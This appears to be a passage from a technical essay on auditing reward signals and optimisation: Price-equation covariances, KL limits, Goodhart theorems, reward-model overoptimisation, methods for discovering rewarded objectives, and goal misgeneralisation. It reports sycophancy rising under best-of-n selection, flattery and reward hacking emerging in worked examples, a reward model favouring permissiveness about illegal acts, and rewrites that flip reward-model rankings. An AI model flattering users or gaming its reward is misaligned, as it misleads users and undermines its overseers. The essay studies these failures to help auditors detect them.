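The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the last term covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that the covariance describes only the part of evolutionary change due to natural selection, and that the equation in its most abstract form does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds. Both limits also apply to optimisers. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the equation to both learning algorithms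 and natural selection.

A similar formula covers best-of-n selection, in which a system draws n replies and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this selection changes the mean of an attribute by n times the covariance between the attribute and q^(n − 1), where q is the reply's score quantile (its rank among all replies, from 0 to 1).

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether such measurements predict changes in sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user leans toward a wrong answer, had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions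 and less common on the rest. They measured the score gap on replies from one model and selected among replies from another, so the result was not true by construction. But they used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select replies, so an auditor would have to repeat the measurement for each reward model.

### Four replies and a wellbeing score

An invented chatbot has four equally likely types of reply. Its makers define a "wellbeing score" as the average of how often users give the reply a thumbs-up and how often they return the next day. True help is how much the reply benefits the user, and we can assign it values only because the example is made up.

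| Reply type | Thumbs-up rate | Return rate | "Wellbeing score" | True help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Solves it and invites more chat | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Flatters | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| Unhelpful | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

The mean score is 0.55 and mean help is 0.475. The mean of score times help is 0.27375, so the covariance of score and help is 0.27375 − 0.55 × 0.475 = +0.0125. Flattery is 1 for the flattering reply and 0 for the others, so its covariance with score is 0.85/4 − 0.55 × 0.25 = +0.075. At the start, the optimiser raises both help and flattery, but flattery six times as fast. The factor of six depends on the scales used for help and flattery, which differ. If we divide each covariance by the attribute's standard deviation, flattery still rises between four and five times as fast.

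For a yes-or-no attribute like flattery, the covariance also equals the share of replies that have the attribute, times the share that don't, times the gap between the two groups' average scores. Here that is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.075. If only one reply in a hundred were flattering, the same gap would give a covariance of about 0.004, so a model that rarely flatters is slow to start flattering even when flattery raises the average score by just as much.

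Stronger optimisation gives these results:

| Strength L | Solves | Solves, invites more | Flatters | Unhelpful | Mean help | Covariance with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.475 | +0.013 |
| 1 | 23% | 27% | 33% | 17% | 0.479 | −0.004 |
| 2 | 20% | 27% | 41% | 11% | 0.469 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 14% | 25% | 56% | 4% | 0.420 | −0.029 |

The score keeps rising as L increases, but help peaks at just under 0.480 when L is about 0.76, falls below its starting value a little after L = 1.5, and approaches 0.2 as flattery displaces everything else.

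The direction reverses because of the unhelpful reply. It is low on both score and help, so at first the score looks like a fair guide to help, and most of the early gain comes from removing that reply. Among the other three replies, help falls as the score rises. Once unhelpful replies are rare, the optimiser can raise the score only by replacing better replies with flattery. An auditor who measured the covariance only before training would correctly report that the score favours help, but this would be wrong for the shipped model if training went as far as L = 4. The auditor needs to measure at the optimisation strength the company uses.

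### Measuring how hard an optimiser pushes

L is a poor measure of strength on its own, because it depends on the scale of the scores. If the engineers doubled every score, L = 2 would have the effect that L = 4 has now. The usual alternative is the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one:

KL = Σ p_L(y) × ln(p_L(y) / p₀(y))

KL, measured in nats, is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the system concentrates on replies that used to be rare. In the example, it is about 0.03 nats at L = 1 and 0.31 at L = 4, and its maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39, when every reply is flattery.

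Best-of-n selection has a convenient limit, which Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits to Beirami and colleagues:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.19 nats for the best of two, 1.84 for the best of 16 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. It can also be applied to launch decisions. A team that releases the better-scoring of two versions applies at most 0.19 nats of pressure. If it does this twenty times, each time with a fresh pair of versions, the limits add up to 3.9 nats, which is also the limit for a single choice among about 130 versions. The team can apply up to this much pressure without thinking of any one choice as heavy optimisation.

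KL has two weaknesses as a basis for a rule. First, it doesn't allow fair comparisons between methods. In the four-reply example, choosing the better of two random replies gives a KL of 0.174 and mean help of 0.481, while exponential reweighting reaches the same KL at L = 2.8 with mean help of only 0.452. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a large difference of this kind in language models, where reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement or damage. Second, KL doesn't reliably measure how much a model has been optimised. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without optimising anything, and that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Wahi makes the related point that distance from the starting model doesn't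 determine how vulnerable a method is, since an exploit may lie close to it.

KL is also an average over all questions. Suppose a chatbot goes from flattering 1 per cent of the time to 99 per cent on one question in a thousand. The divergence on those questions is 4.5 nats, but the average over all questions is 0.0045, far less than in the four-reply example at L = 1. If the affected questions come mostly from people in a mental health crisis, a limit on average KL would not protect them. A rule that uses KL should name the method of optimisation and set separate limits for the groups of users it is meant to protect.

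### When a proxy turns harmful

Random error in a proxy does not by itself make optimisation harmful. If the score equals true help plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for higher scores still raises help, but by less than it raises the score. If the two variances are equal, help rises half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues use this model to argue that the declines they observed must have some other cause.

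*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proposes that the cause is competition for resources. In its model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but a constraint prevents all of them from rising together. An AI system maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

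Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Overall value is the sum of the four attributes, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, overall value rose at first and then fell, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

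The main theorem is the stronger result that optimising any such incomplete proxy eventually pushes overall value below any given level, if two conditions hold. First, for every level of value, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded), so that no attribute can rise or fall forever without breaking the constraint or taking value below that level. Second, an attribute left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

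Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. To show that it is too weak, he considers two goods, x and y, with true value x + y, where neither can be negative and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The proxy is x alone, and maximising it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Value falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each good, but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only one ends badly. It is too strong because it excludes every measure of value with a lower limit, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

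Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, optimising the proxy completely leaves people worse off than they are now. This result is the more useful one for someone writing constraints, because they can ask whether the condition holds for a particular product. For a chatbot, they could ask whether any gain in satisfaction would make up for users losing all ability to manage without it. If not, nobody should optimise the proxy to its limit. But both theorems describe only the end of the process, not how soon it comes, and real companies stop well short of complete optimisation.

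Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the true reward can rise and then fall as an agent optimises a proxy. They represent each possible way of behaving as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. Any reward is a direction in this space, and maximising it means moving as far as possible in that direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, optimising the proxy almost always increases both rewards at first. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which may reduce the true reward.

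Suppose a walker wants to get as far north as possible but follows a compass needle that points just north of east. They make progress north until they hit a wall running from north-west to south-east. From there, they can get further in the needle's direction only by following the wall south-east, which takes them back south. In the four-reply example, the wall is the point where there are no unhelpful replies left to remove.

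In experiments with small artificial environments such as grid worlds, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward eventually dropped in 19.3 per cent of cases. That figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it can't serve as an estimate for chatbots or feeds. Wahi also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues that allows for four patterns: steady improvement, improvement then decline, immediate decline, and decline then improvement.

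### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier and colleagues claim that nobody can know where the breaking point lies. Their argument concerns the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal, meaning how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had proved, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that this tail determines whether optimising too hard is merely useless or does harm. Maier and colleagues reason that nobody can know the tail, because nobody can write the true goal down as a formula.

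*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. When the goal is light-tailed and the discrepancy heavy-tailed, optimisation can then be harmful, whereas under independence it would only be useless. The goal also collapses faster if the discrepancy's tail is somewhat lighter. Someone who knew how heavy the tail was would therefore still need to know how the discrepancy depends on the goal. This complicates the theory that Maier and colleagues rely on but supports their conclusion that the breaking point is hard to find.

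The best evidence against them started with Gao and colleagues' 2022 study. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices and then optimised GPT-3-type language models against the proxies. The gold score rose and later fell. With d as the square root of KL, they fitted two curves:

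best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so anyone who can estimate them under light optimisation can calculate the peak's location. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more data gave better results. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

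Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline but helps less each time. The effect of chatbot size is less certain. Gao and colleagues saw little effect, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they compared only two sizes. It also cites some work in which a larger model overoptimised less and other work in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more.

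The most direct update is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who ask how far one can safely optimise against a reward model trained on M comparisons. They prove that in a simplified model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that point, extra optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.97 or more when the labels contained no noise. By this formula, 500 times as much data justifies only about twice the KL budget and raises the achievable gain by about 40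 per cent.

This looks like a safe limit calculated before optimisation begins, which Maier and colleagues consider impossible. But the experiments tested the height of the peak, which Aouad and colleagues found by checking gold scores at many strengths, and did not test whether a budget set from M alone would have stopped at the right place. A more serious limitation is that their model assumes comparisons may be noisy but always favour the truly better answer on average. If raters like flattery, more comparisons teach the reward model to predict that liking more accurately. In the four-reply example, the score contains no estimation error, as if M were infinite, so the rule would allow an unlimited budget even though help peaks at 0.016 nats.

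A more practical way to test the claim is to use the reweighting formula. An auditor collects replies from the model before optimisation, records each one's score and has people judge how helpful it is. They can then calculate mean help at any L by weighting each reply by exp(L × s). In the four-reply example, this gives the whole table, including the breaking point, without training anything. The method works as long as the sample contains the replies that will later dominate. To see how the tail problem can defeat it, suppose one reply in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 3 points above all the others. At L = 4, its weight relative to each of the others is exp(12), or about 163,000, so it makes up 62 per cent of replies. A sample of 10,000 would miss it about nine times out of ten.

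The claim is therefore too strong in general. People can predict the breaking point if they have a trustworthy measure of the goal and the optimiser stays within the range of replies they have sampled. But the claim is roughly right for the case its authors care most about, which is heavy optimisation of a goal that nobody can measure well.

Someone who can't predict when true value will start to fall may still notice when it does. Neth suggests optimising until that happens, then stopping to build a better proxy, which requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. The sign of the proxy's covariance with rated help, under the current mix of replies, shows whether a little more optimisation would make things better. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, but it needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.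 Both approaches require the effects to show up quickly. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos reduced watch time at first and raised it only later, so a rule that reacted to the first figures would have given the wrong answer.

### Unmeasured attributes and new options

An auditor can calculate the covariance only for attributes that somebody has measured. Rating the four replies for flattery and help, for example, wouldn't show whether users were becoming dependent on the chatbot. Software that proposes attributes to measure can find some that people overlooked, but it can't show that none are missing.

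Limiting KL gives some protection here. A step in Aouad and colleagues' proof shows that if true reward starts out normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a change of K nats can shift its mean by at most σ × √(2K). The same bound holds for any normally distributed attribute of the replies, measured or not. At 0.31 nats, the mean of such an attribute can move by at most about 0.8 standard deviations. At 10 nats, the strongest best-of-n selection that Gao and colleagues tried, the limit is about 4.5 standard deviations, which rules out very little. The guarantee is also weaker for attributes with heavy tails.

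The other gap is that the formula assumes a fixed set of options. It describes how their shares change, but optimisation can also change the options or add new ones. Wahi notes that a language model technically gives every possible text some probability, so training never creates a reply from nothing. But training can make a reply common when nobody would have seen it in any realistic sample before. In feeds, new options also come from outside, as when the Polish party's media team responded to Facebook's ranking with angrier posts.

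In biology, the last term of Price's equation, which covers changes in the trait itself, accounts for part of this effect. Suppose that in the four-reply example, training to L = 1 also teaches the chatbot to hold back part of the solution when it invites more chat, so that the help this reply gives falls from 0.7 to 0.5. This type makes up 27 per cent of replies, so the change lowers mean help by 0.054, while selection raises it by 0.004. An auditor who calculated only the covariances from the original replies would report the small gain from selection and miss the net loss of 0.05, which is about twelve times as large.

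## Finding out what a reward signal rewards

An auditor may be able to score any reply with a reward model and still not know which attributes to measure for the covariance formula. The auditor can't identify them from the scores, because two replies to the same question differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes, but the choice fits a preference for names early in the alphabet equally well. The standard statistical model behind reward models treats all such differences as equally plausible explanations.

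Several methods turn scores or choices into a list of attributes. Most find attributes that accompany a high score, which are not always the ones that cause it.

### Obj-Disco, step by step

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, built Obj-Disco, a program that approximates a reward by a short weighted list of objectives in plain English. It compares four or five checkpoints, which are copies of a chatbot saved at intervals during training. Changes between checkpoints help to separate what the reward reinforces from habits the chatbot already had. Each round has four steps:

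1. The program draws 100 prompts at random and looks at how every checkpoint answers them. It compares the actual reward for each answer with the reward that the current list predicts, and keeps the 25 prompts where the list fits worst.
2. A language model reads the answers to these prompts in order, from the first checkpoint to the last, three prompts at a time. For each batch it proposes two objectives of five to ten words, such as "Increase response length and verbosity". It also sees the objectives already on the list, so that it looks for new ones.
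3. Another language model call scores the answers on each proposed objective. A linear regression on the earlier checkpoints sets the weights, and the program picks the proposal that leaves the smallest error on the last checkpoint. This selection is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single addition each time and never revisits earlier choices.
4. The winner joins the list only if it passes two checks. Judge models that read its description must give scores close to the program's own, which is the test of interpretability. Its average score must also follow a steady trend across the checkpoints, either a straight line or a curve that flattens out.

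Both checks are weaker than they sound. GPT-4o-mini produces the program's scores and is also one of the two judges whose average confirms them. The trend check allows a mean squared error of 0.12, or a typical error of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An outside auditor will rarely get a company's checkpoints, but anyone who can query the reward can train a small open model against it and save checkpoints from that run. Chen and colleagues studied public reward models this way. The auditor can do this before the company trains its main model, although a larger model might respond to the same reward differently.

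### Where "over 90 per cent" comes from

Chen and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding conversations, following general instructions, and a mixture of maths, coding and safety questions. In some runs the reward was an average of three known objectives, such as thoroughness, clarity and ethics. In others it came from the public reward models DeBERTaV3 and Skywork-Reward-V2, or from a reward model the team had trained to prefer friendly, funny answers.

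They report that Obj-Disco consistently captures over 90 per cent of "reward behavior". To get this figure, they trained a new chatbot on the discovered list in place of the real reward, and then scored its answers with the real reward:

Model-Fit = average real reward after training on the list / average real reward after training on the real reward

Model-Fit is a demanding test in one respect, because the list has to work as a training signal. But it depends on where the reward's zero lies, and it doesn't measure the share of the reward that the list explains. Suppose the chatbot averages 6 points before training, 10 after training on the real reward and 9 after training on the list. Model-Fit is 90 per cent, although the list has reproduced only three quarters of the gain. The untrained chatbot would get 60 per cent.

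A study with people gave more modest results. Sixteen participants made 480 judgements, each time reading an answer from the chatbot trained on the real reward and choosing the most similar of four others. They chose the answer from Obj-Disco's chatbot 35.6 per cent of the time, the untrained model's 20.6 per cent, and those from two simpler discovery methods 27.1 and 16.7 per cent. Obj-Disco's lead is statistically significant, but random guessing would have picked its chatbot 25 per cent of the time, so the imitation was far from exact.

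### An incentive nobody had asked for

For their case study, Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot against a public reward model intended to promote helpfulness. In one run, the objectives Obj-Disco returned included specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). The team read a sample of the trained chatbot's answers to confirm that it showed these behaviours.

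Over 34 runs, 58.8 per cent of Obj-Disco's lists contained at least one objective that a language model flagged as misaligned. A fixed list of 15 objectives identified a misaligned one in 44.1 per cent of runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The simplest method, which asks a language model for all the objectives at once, never produced a misaligned one, although in other experiments it sometimes came close to Obj-Disco on Model-Fit. A high Model-Fit is therefore little reassurance that a method has found the harmful incentives, which may carry small weights.

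A single run thus missed the problem about 41 per cent of the time. If runs are independent, three would all miss it in about 7 per cent of audits (0.412³), so an auditor should repeat the search. Runs can also disagree. Another list from the same case study included "Reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities", which is nearly the opposite of the objective quoted above. When runs disagree, the auditor has something to test but does not yet know what the reward favours.

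The team also replaced a misaligned objective with a corrective one and retrained the chatbot. They then ran Obj-Disco ten more times, and none of the lists contained a misaligned incentive. This is encouraging, though it would be more convincing if a different method had confirmed the result.

Developers could use the same search to choose between reward models. On one set of conversations, a chatbot trained against the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model learned to refuse harmful requests, while one trained against the 1-billion-parameter version learned to hedge. The larger model also rewarded "empathetic validation and normalization of feelings", with a weight of 0.44.

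### Reading the preference data

An auditor can start earlier, with the human choices that a reward model learns from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert both replies in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference, for example "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being chosen when length is held constant.

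The steps before the regression don't use the raters' choices, but they already show which preferences the data could reveal. For example, if the two replies in every pair are equally polite, adding more raters won't show whether people like politeness.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, and so train on contradictory signals. The team then reversed the recorded preference in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing scores 25 per cent, without harming its other abilities.

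On average, the features achieved 67 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They are likely to miss correctness, which embeddings capture poorly, so the team removed questions with objectively correct answers. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), has a language model write principles that explain the choices and then tests them with AI annotators. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, it produced fewer statistically significant preferences and missed the unsafe preferences on LMArena.

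### Opening the reward model

Someone with access to a reward model's internals can look at what it learned from its preference data, which show only what it could have learned. A forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describes training sparse autoencoders on the inner layers of an existing 7-billion-parameter preference model to find the features that most raised or lowered its reward. The researchers used these features to write a "jailbreak" reply by hand.

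Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the autoencoder inside a new reward model. The score is then a plain sum,

reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_Mw_M

where z is how active each feature is and w is its weight. Anyone can read off how much a feature contributed to a score, and changing a weight affects only the replies in which that feature is active. The meaning of a feature is less certain. GPT-4o names each one after reading texts that activate it, and its explanation of a feature called "Calculations and programming" also covers "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme".

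In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) choose ten concepts in advance, including helpfulness, truthfulness, verbosity and safety, so they don't have to name features afterwards. One part of their model scores a reply on each concept, and another weights the scores according to the question. Flattery isn't among the ten, so any reward for it would have to show up under another concept, probably helpfulness. They also warn about leakage. When the underlying language model had probably been trained on the dataset already, its representations correlated strongly with the concepts from the start, and training on concept labels brought no improvement.

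### Correlation, cause and paired edits

In Community Alignment, one of Movva and colleagues' datasets, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The raters weren't obviously hostile to the environment, since 75 per cent of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the team concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. The replies probably lost votes for that reason, but a reward model trained on the votes might learn to mark down sustainability everywhere. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that the features they identified cause people's choices, and point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't.

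Finding out whether an attribute raises a reward model's score is much easier than establishing afterwards why people chose as they did, because an auditor can run the experiment. In a paired edit, the auditor changes one attribute of a reply, keeps everything else the same, including the facts and length, and compares the scores of the two versions.

Here is an invented chatbot that usually flatters people when it gives a detailed answer:

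| Reply | Share of replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and plain | 40% | 1.0 |
| Brief and flattering | 10% | 0.8 |
| Detailed and plain | 10% | 3.0 |
| Detailed and flattering | 40% | 2.8 |

Flattering replies score 2.4 on average and plain ones 1.4, so the covariance between flattery and score is positive, at 0.25. The auditor then replaces the compliments in each flattering reply with neutral sentences of the same length. The score rises from 0.8 to 1.0 for brief replies and from 2.8 to 3.0 for detailed ones, so flattery lowers the score by 0.2. The covariance is positive only because flattering replies tend to be more detailed, and detail raises the score by 2.

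The auditor needs both numbers. The covariance correctly predicts the effect of light optimisation. Under the exponential reweighting of the previous section, the share of flattering replies climbs from 50 to about 72 per cent at L = 1.75. After that, nearly all replies are detailed, so the ones without flattery gain share, and flattery falls to 35 per cent by L = 10. A developer who saw only the covariance might retrain the reward model to stop rewarding flattery, even though it already penalises flattery and the problem is the chatbot's habit of pairing flattery with detail.

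*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) presents rewrites that reverse the rankings given by four real reward models, one of them deliberately poisoned. In one example, a reward model correctly ranked 2 August 1776 above 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The researchers then added a warning to the right answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a line to the wrong answer calling it helpful and safe, and the model ranked the wrong answer higher. Other reversals needed only a change of wording, such as synonyms.

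The researchers searched for rewrites that reversed a ranking, so their examples don't show how often an ordinary edit would do so. The added warning is also a poor paired edit because it changes what the reader learns about the answer. The other answer gained a sentence too, so it's unclear which addition reversed the ranking.

If swapping synonyms can change a reward model's score, a single pair of replies that differ in some attribute is weak evidence that the model rewards that attribute. The auditor should test many pairs. If the score differences between paired versions have a standard deviation of 1, an average effect of 0.2 would be twice its standard error after about 100 pairs, or 200 queries to the reward model. The auditor should also make placebo edits, which reword a reply without changing the attribute, to measure how much rewording alone changes the score.

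The result applies only to the kinds of reply that the auditor edited, since a reward model might favour flattery in personal conversations and penalise it in maths. The auditor also has to suspect an attribute before editing it, so paired edits work best on a list of attributes that another method has produced.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | Reward scores and training checkpoints | A training run if none exists, and many language model calls | Incentives with small weights or on prompts outside the sample |
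| Describing preference data (Movva and colleagues) | Pairs of replies and people's choices | Embeddings, a small autoencoder and language model calls | Correctness, attributes that never varied, and quirks of the reward model itself |
| Autoencoder on an existing reward model | The model's internal activations | Training the autoencoder and naming its features | Features that rarely activate or have no clear name |
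| Reward model built around an autoencoder (Zhang and colleagues) | Freedom to replace the reward model | Pretraining on about a billion tokens, then training the reward model | The same, and everything about the reward model it replaces |
| Concept bottleneck (Laguna and colleagues) | Freedom to replace the reward model | Concept labels for many pairs, fewer if chosen well | Anything outside the chosen concepts |
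| Paired edits | Reward scores only | One careful edit and two queries per pair | Attributes nobody suspected |

### The auditor's names are labels too

All these methods produce verbal descriptions, so a sceptic can apply the argument about labels to them too. If the label "wellbeing" is no evidence of what a company's ranking formula does, an auditor's label "supportive tone" deserves no more trust. For example, the "empathetic validation" that Skywork's reward model favoured could mean comforting someone who is grieving or telling an angry person that they are right.

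An auditor can test a name for what a reward signal rewards by using it to predict the reward. The auditor collects replies that weren't used to produce the name and gives them to a scorer who sees the name but never the reward. If the scores predict the reward, the name describes something the reward responds to or at least tracks; otherwise, the auditor should discard the name. An auditor can test a company's own labels the same way. For example, people who haven't seen the code could rate posts for wellbeing, and the auditor could check whether their ratings predict the company's wellbeing score.

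Movva and colleagues run a version of this check on every description. A language model reads the description and decides, for 300 held-out pairs, which reply shows more of the attribute. They keep the description if these verdicts correlate significantly with the feature. This is a low bar, because with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would pass, and that accounts for only 3 per cent of the variation. For 12 descriptions, they also had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset using only the description, and measured the effect on people's choices. Flippant jokes made people more likely to choose a reply on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely to in HH-RLHF, so even a good description needs to be reported with its dataset.

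Obj-Disco includes the check, because its regression uses scores that a language model assigns from the objective's description. But that model also receives a scoring guide and example answers, usually written by another language model call. The guide and examples strongly influence what the objective's name means, so an auditor who reports the name should publish them too.

A name can pass and still be misleading. Suppose "supportive tone" predicts the reward well on fresh replies. The auditor takes a user with a false belief and writes four replies, which score as follows:

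| | Agrees with the user | Corrects the user |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Cool | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Warmth adds 0.1 to the reward and agreement adds 0.9. The name "warmth" predicted the reward only because warm replies usually agree with the user, so "agrees with the user's claims" would be a better name. Testing whether a name predicts the reward can rule out uninformative names, but choosing between two plausible ones requires a paired edit.

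Scores also depend on who gives them. When 15 people scored answers on Obj-Disco's objectives, using the same guides as the language model, their scores correlated with the model's at 0.497. In another study by Chen and colleagues, 20 people saw examples of how answers had changed during training and had to pick the matching objective out of four. They were right 39.9 per cent of the time when Obj-Disco had chosen the examples, against 25 per cent for guessing. A regulator may therefore understand an objective's name differently from a language model, so people should score at least a sample of the answers themselves.

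Even accurate names don't describe everything a reward signal rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that 15 named dimensions captured 6 per cent of the variation in how chatbot replies differ, whereas the best 15 unnamed directions would have captured about 43 per cent. Much of that variation may not matter to anyone, so a result from Movva and colleagues is more informative. Their named features missed about a third of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting people's choices. An auditor can report the size of this gap along with the names, and can read the replies whose rewards the names predict worst.

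## Auditing what a trained model has learned to pursue

An auditor who knew exactly what a reward signal rewards would still not know what the trained model pursues. In the imaginary maze where every door was red, training could not distinguish an agent that sought doors from one that sought red things. Researchers have since produced the same ambiguity in real agents, so the auditor has to examine the model as well as the reward.

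### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to get there reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent could still get through the levels but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the reward it was trained on.

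The reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake. A chatbot could similarly learn to prolong conversations if long conversations had usually preceded high ratings, even though the raters never rewarded length.

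A test for goal misgeneralisation needs a baseline, because an agent can often reach a goal without pursuing it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference could reflect more skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The auditor also has to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by scoring agents on the suspected proxy as well as on the true goal. An agent that scores badly on the true goal but well on the proxy is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

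More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when only 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. In both cases, though, the researchers already suspected that the coin's position mattered, and a developer who has not thought of a particular coincidence will not know to remove it from the training levels.

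### Inferring an objective from behaviour

To infer a goal by *inverse reinforcement learning*, an auditor lists candidate objectives, works out how likely each would make the observed behaviour, and updates their probabilities accordingly. A common assumption, which Langosco and colleagues also discuss, is that an agent with objective R takes a course of action τ with a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that better courses are more likely but mistakes happen. Bayes' rule then gives

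P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

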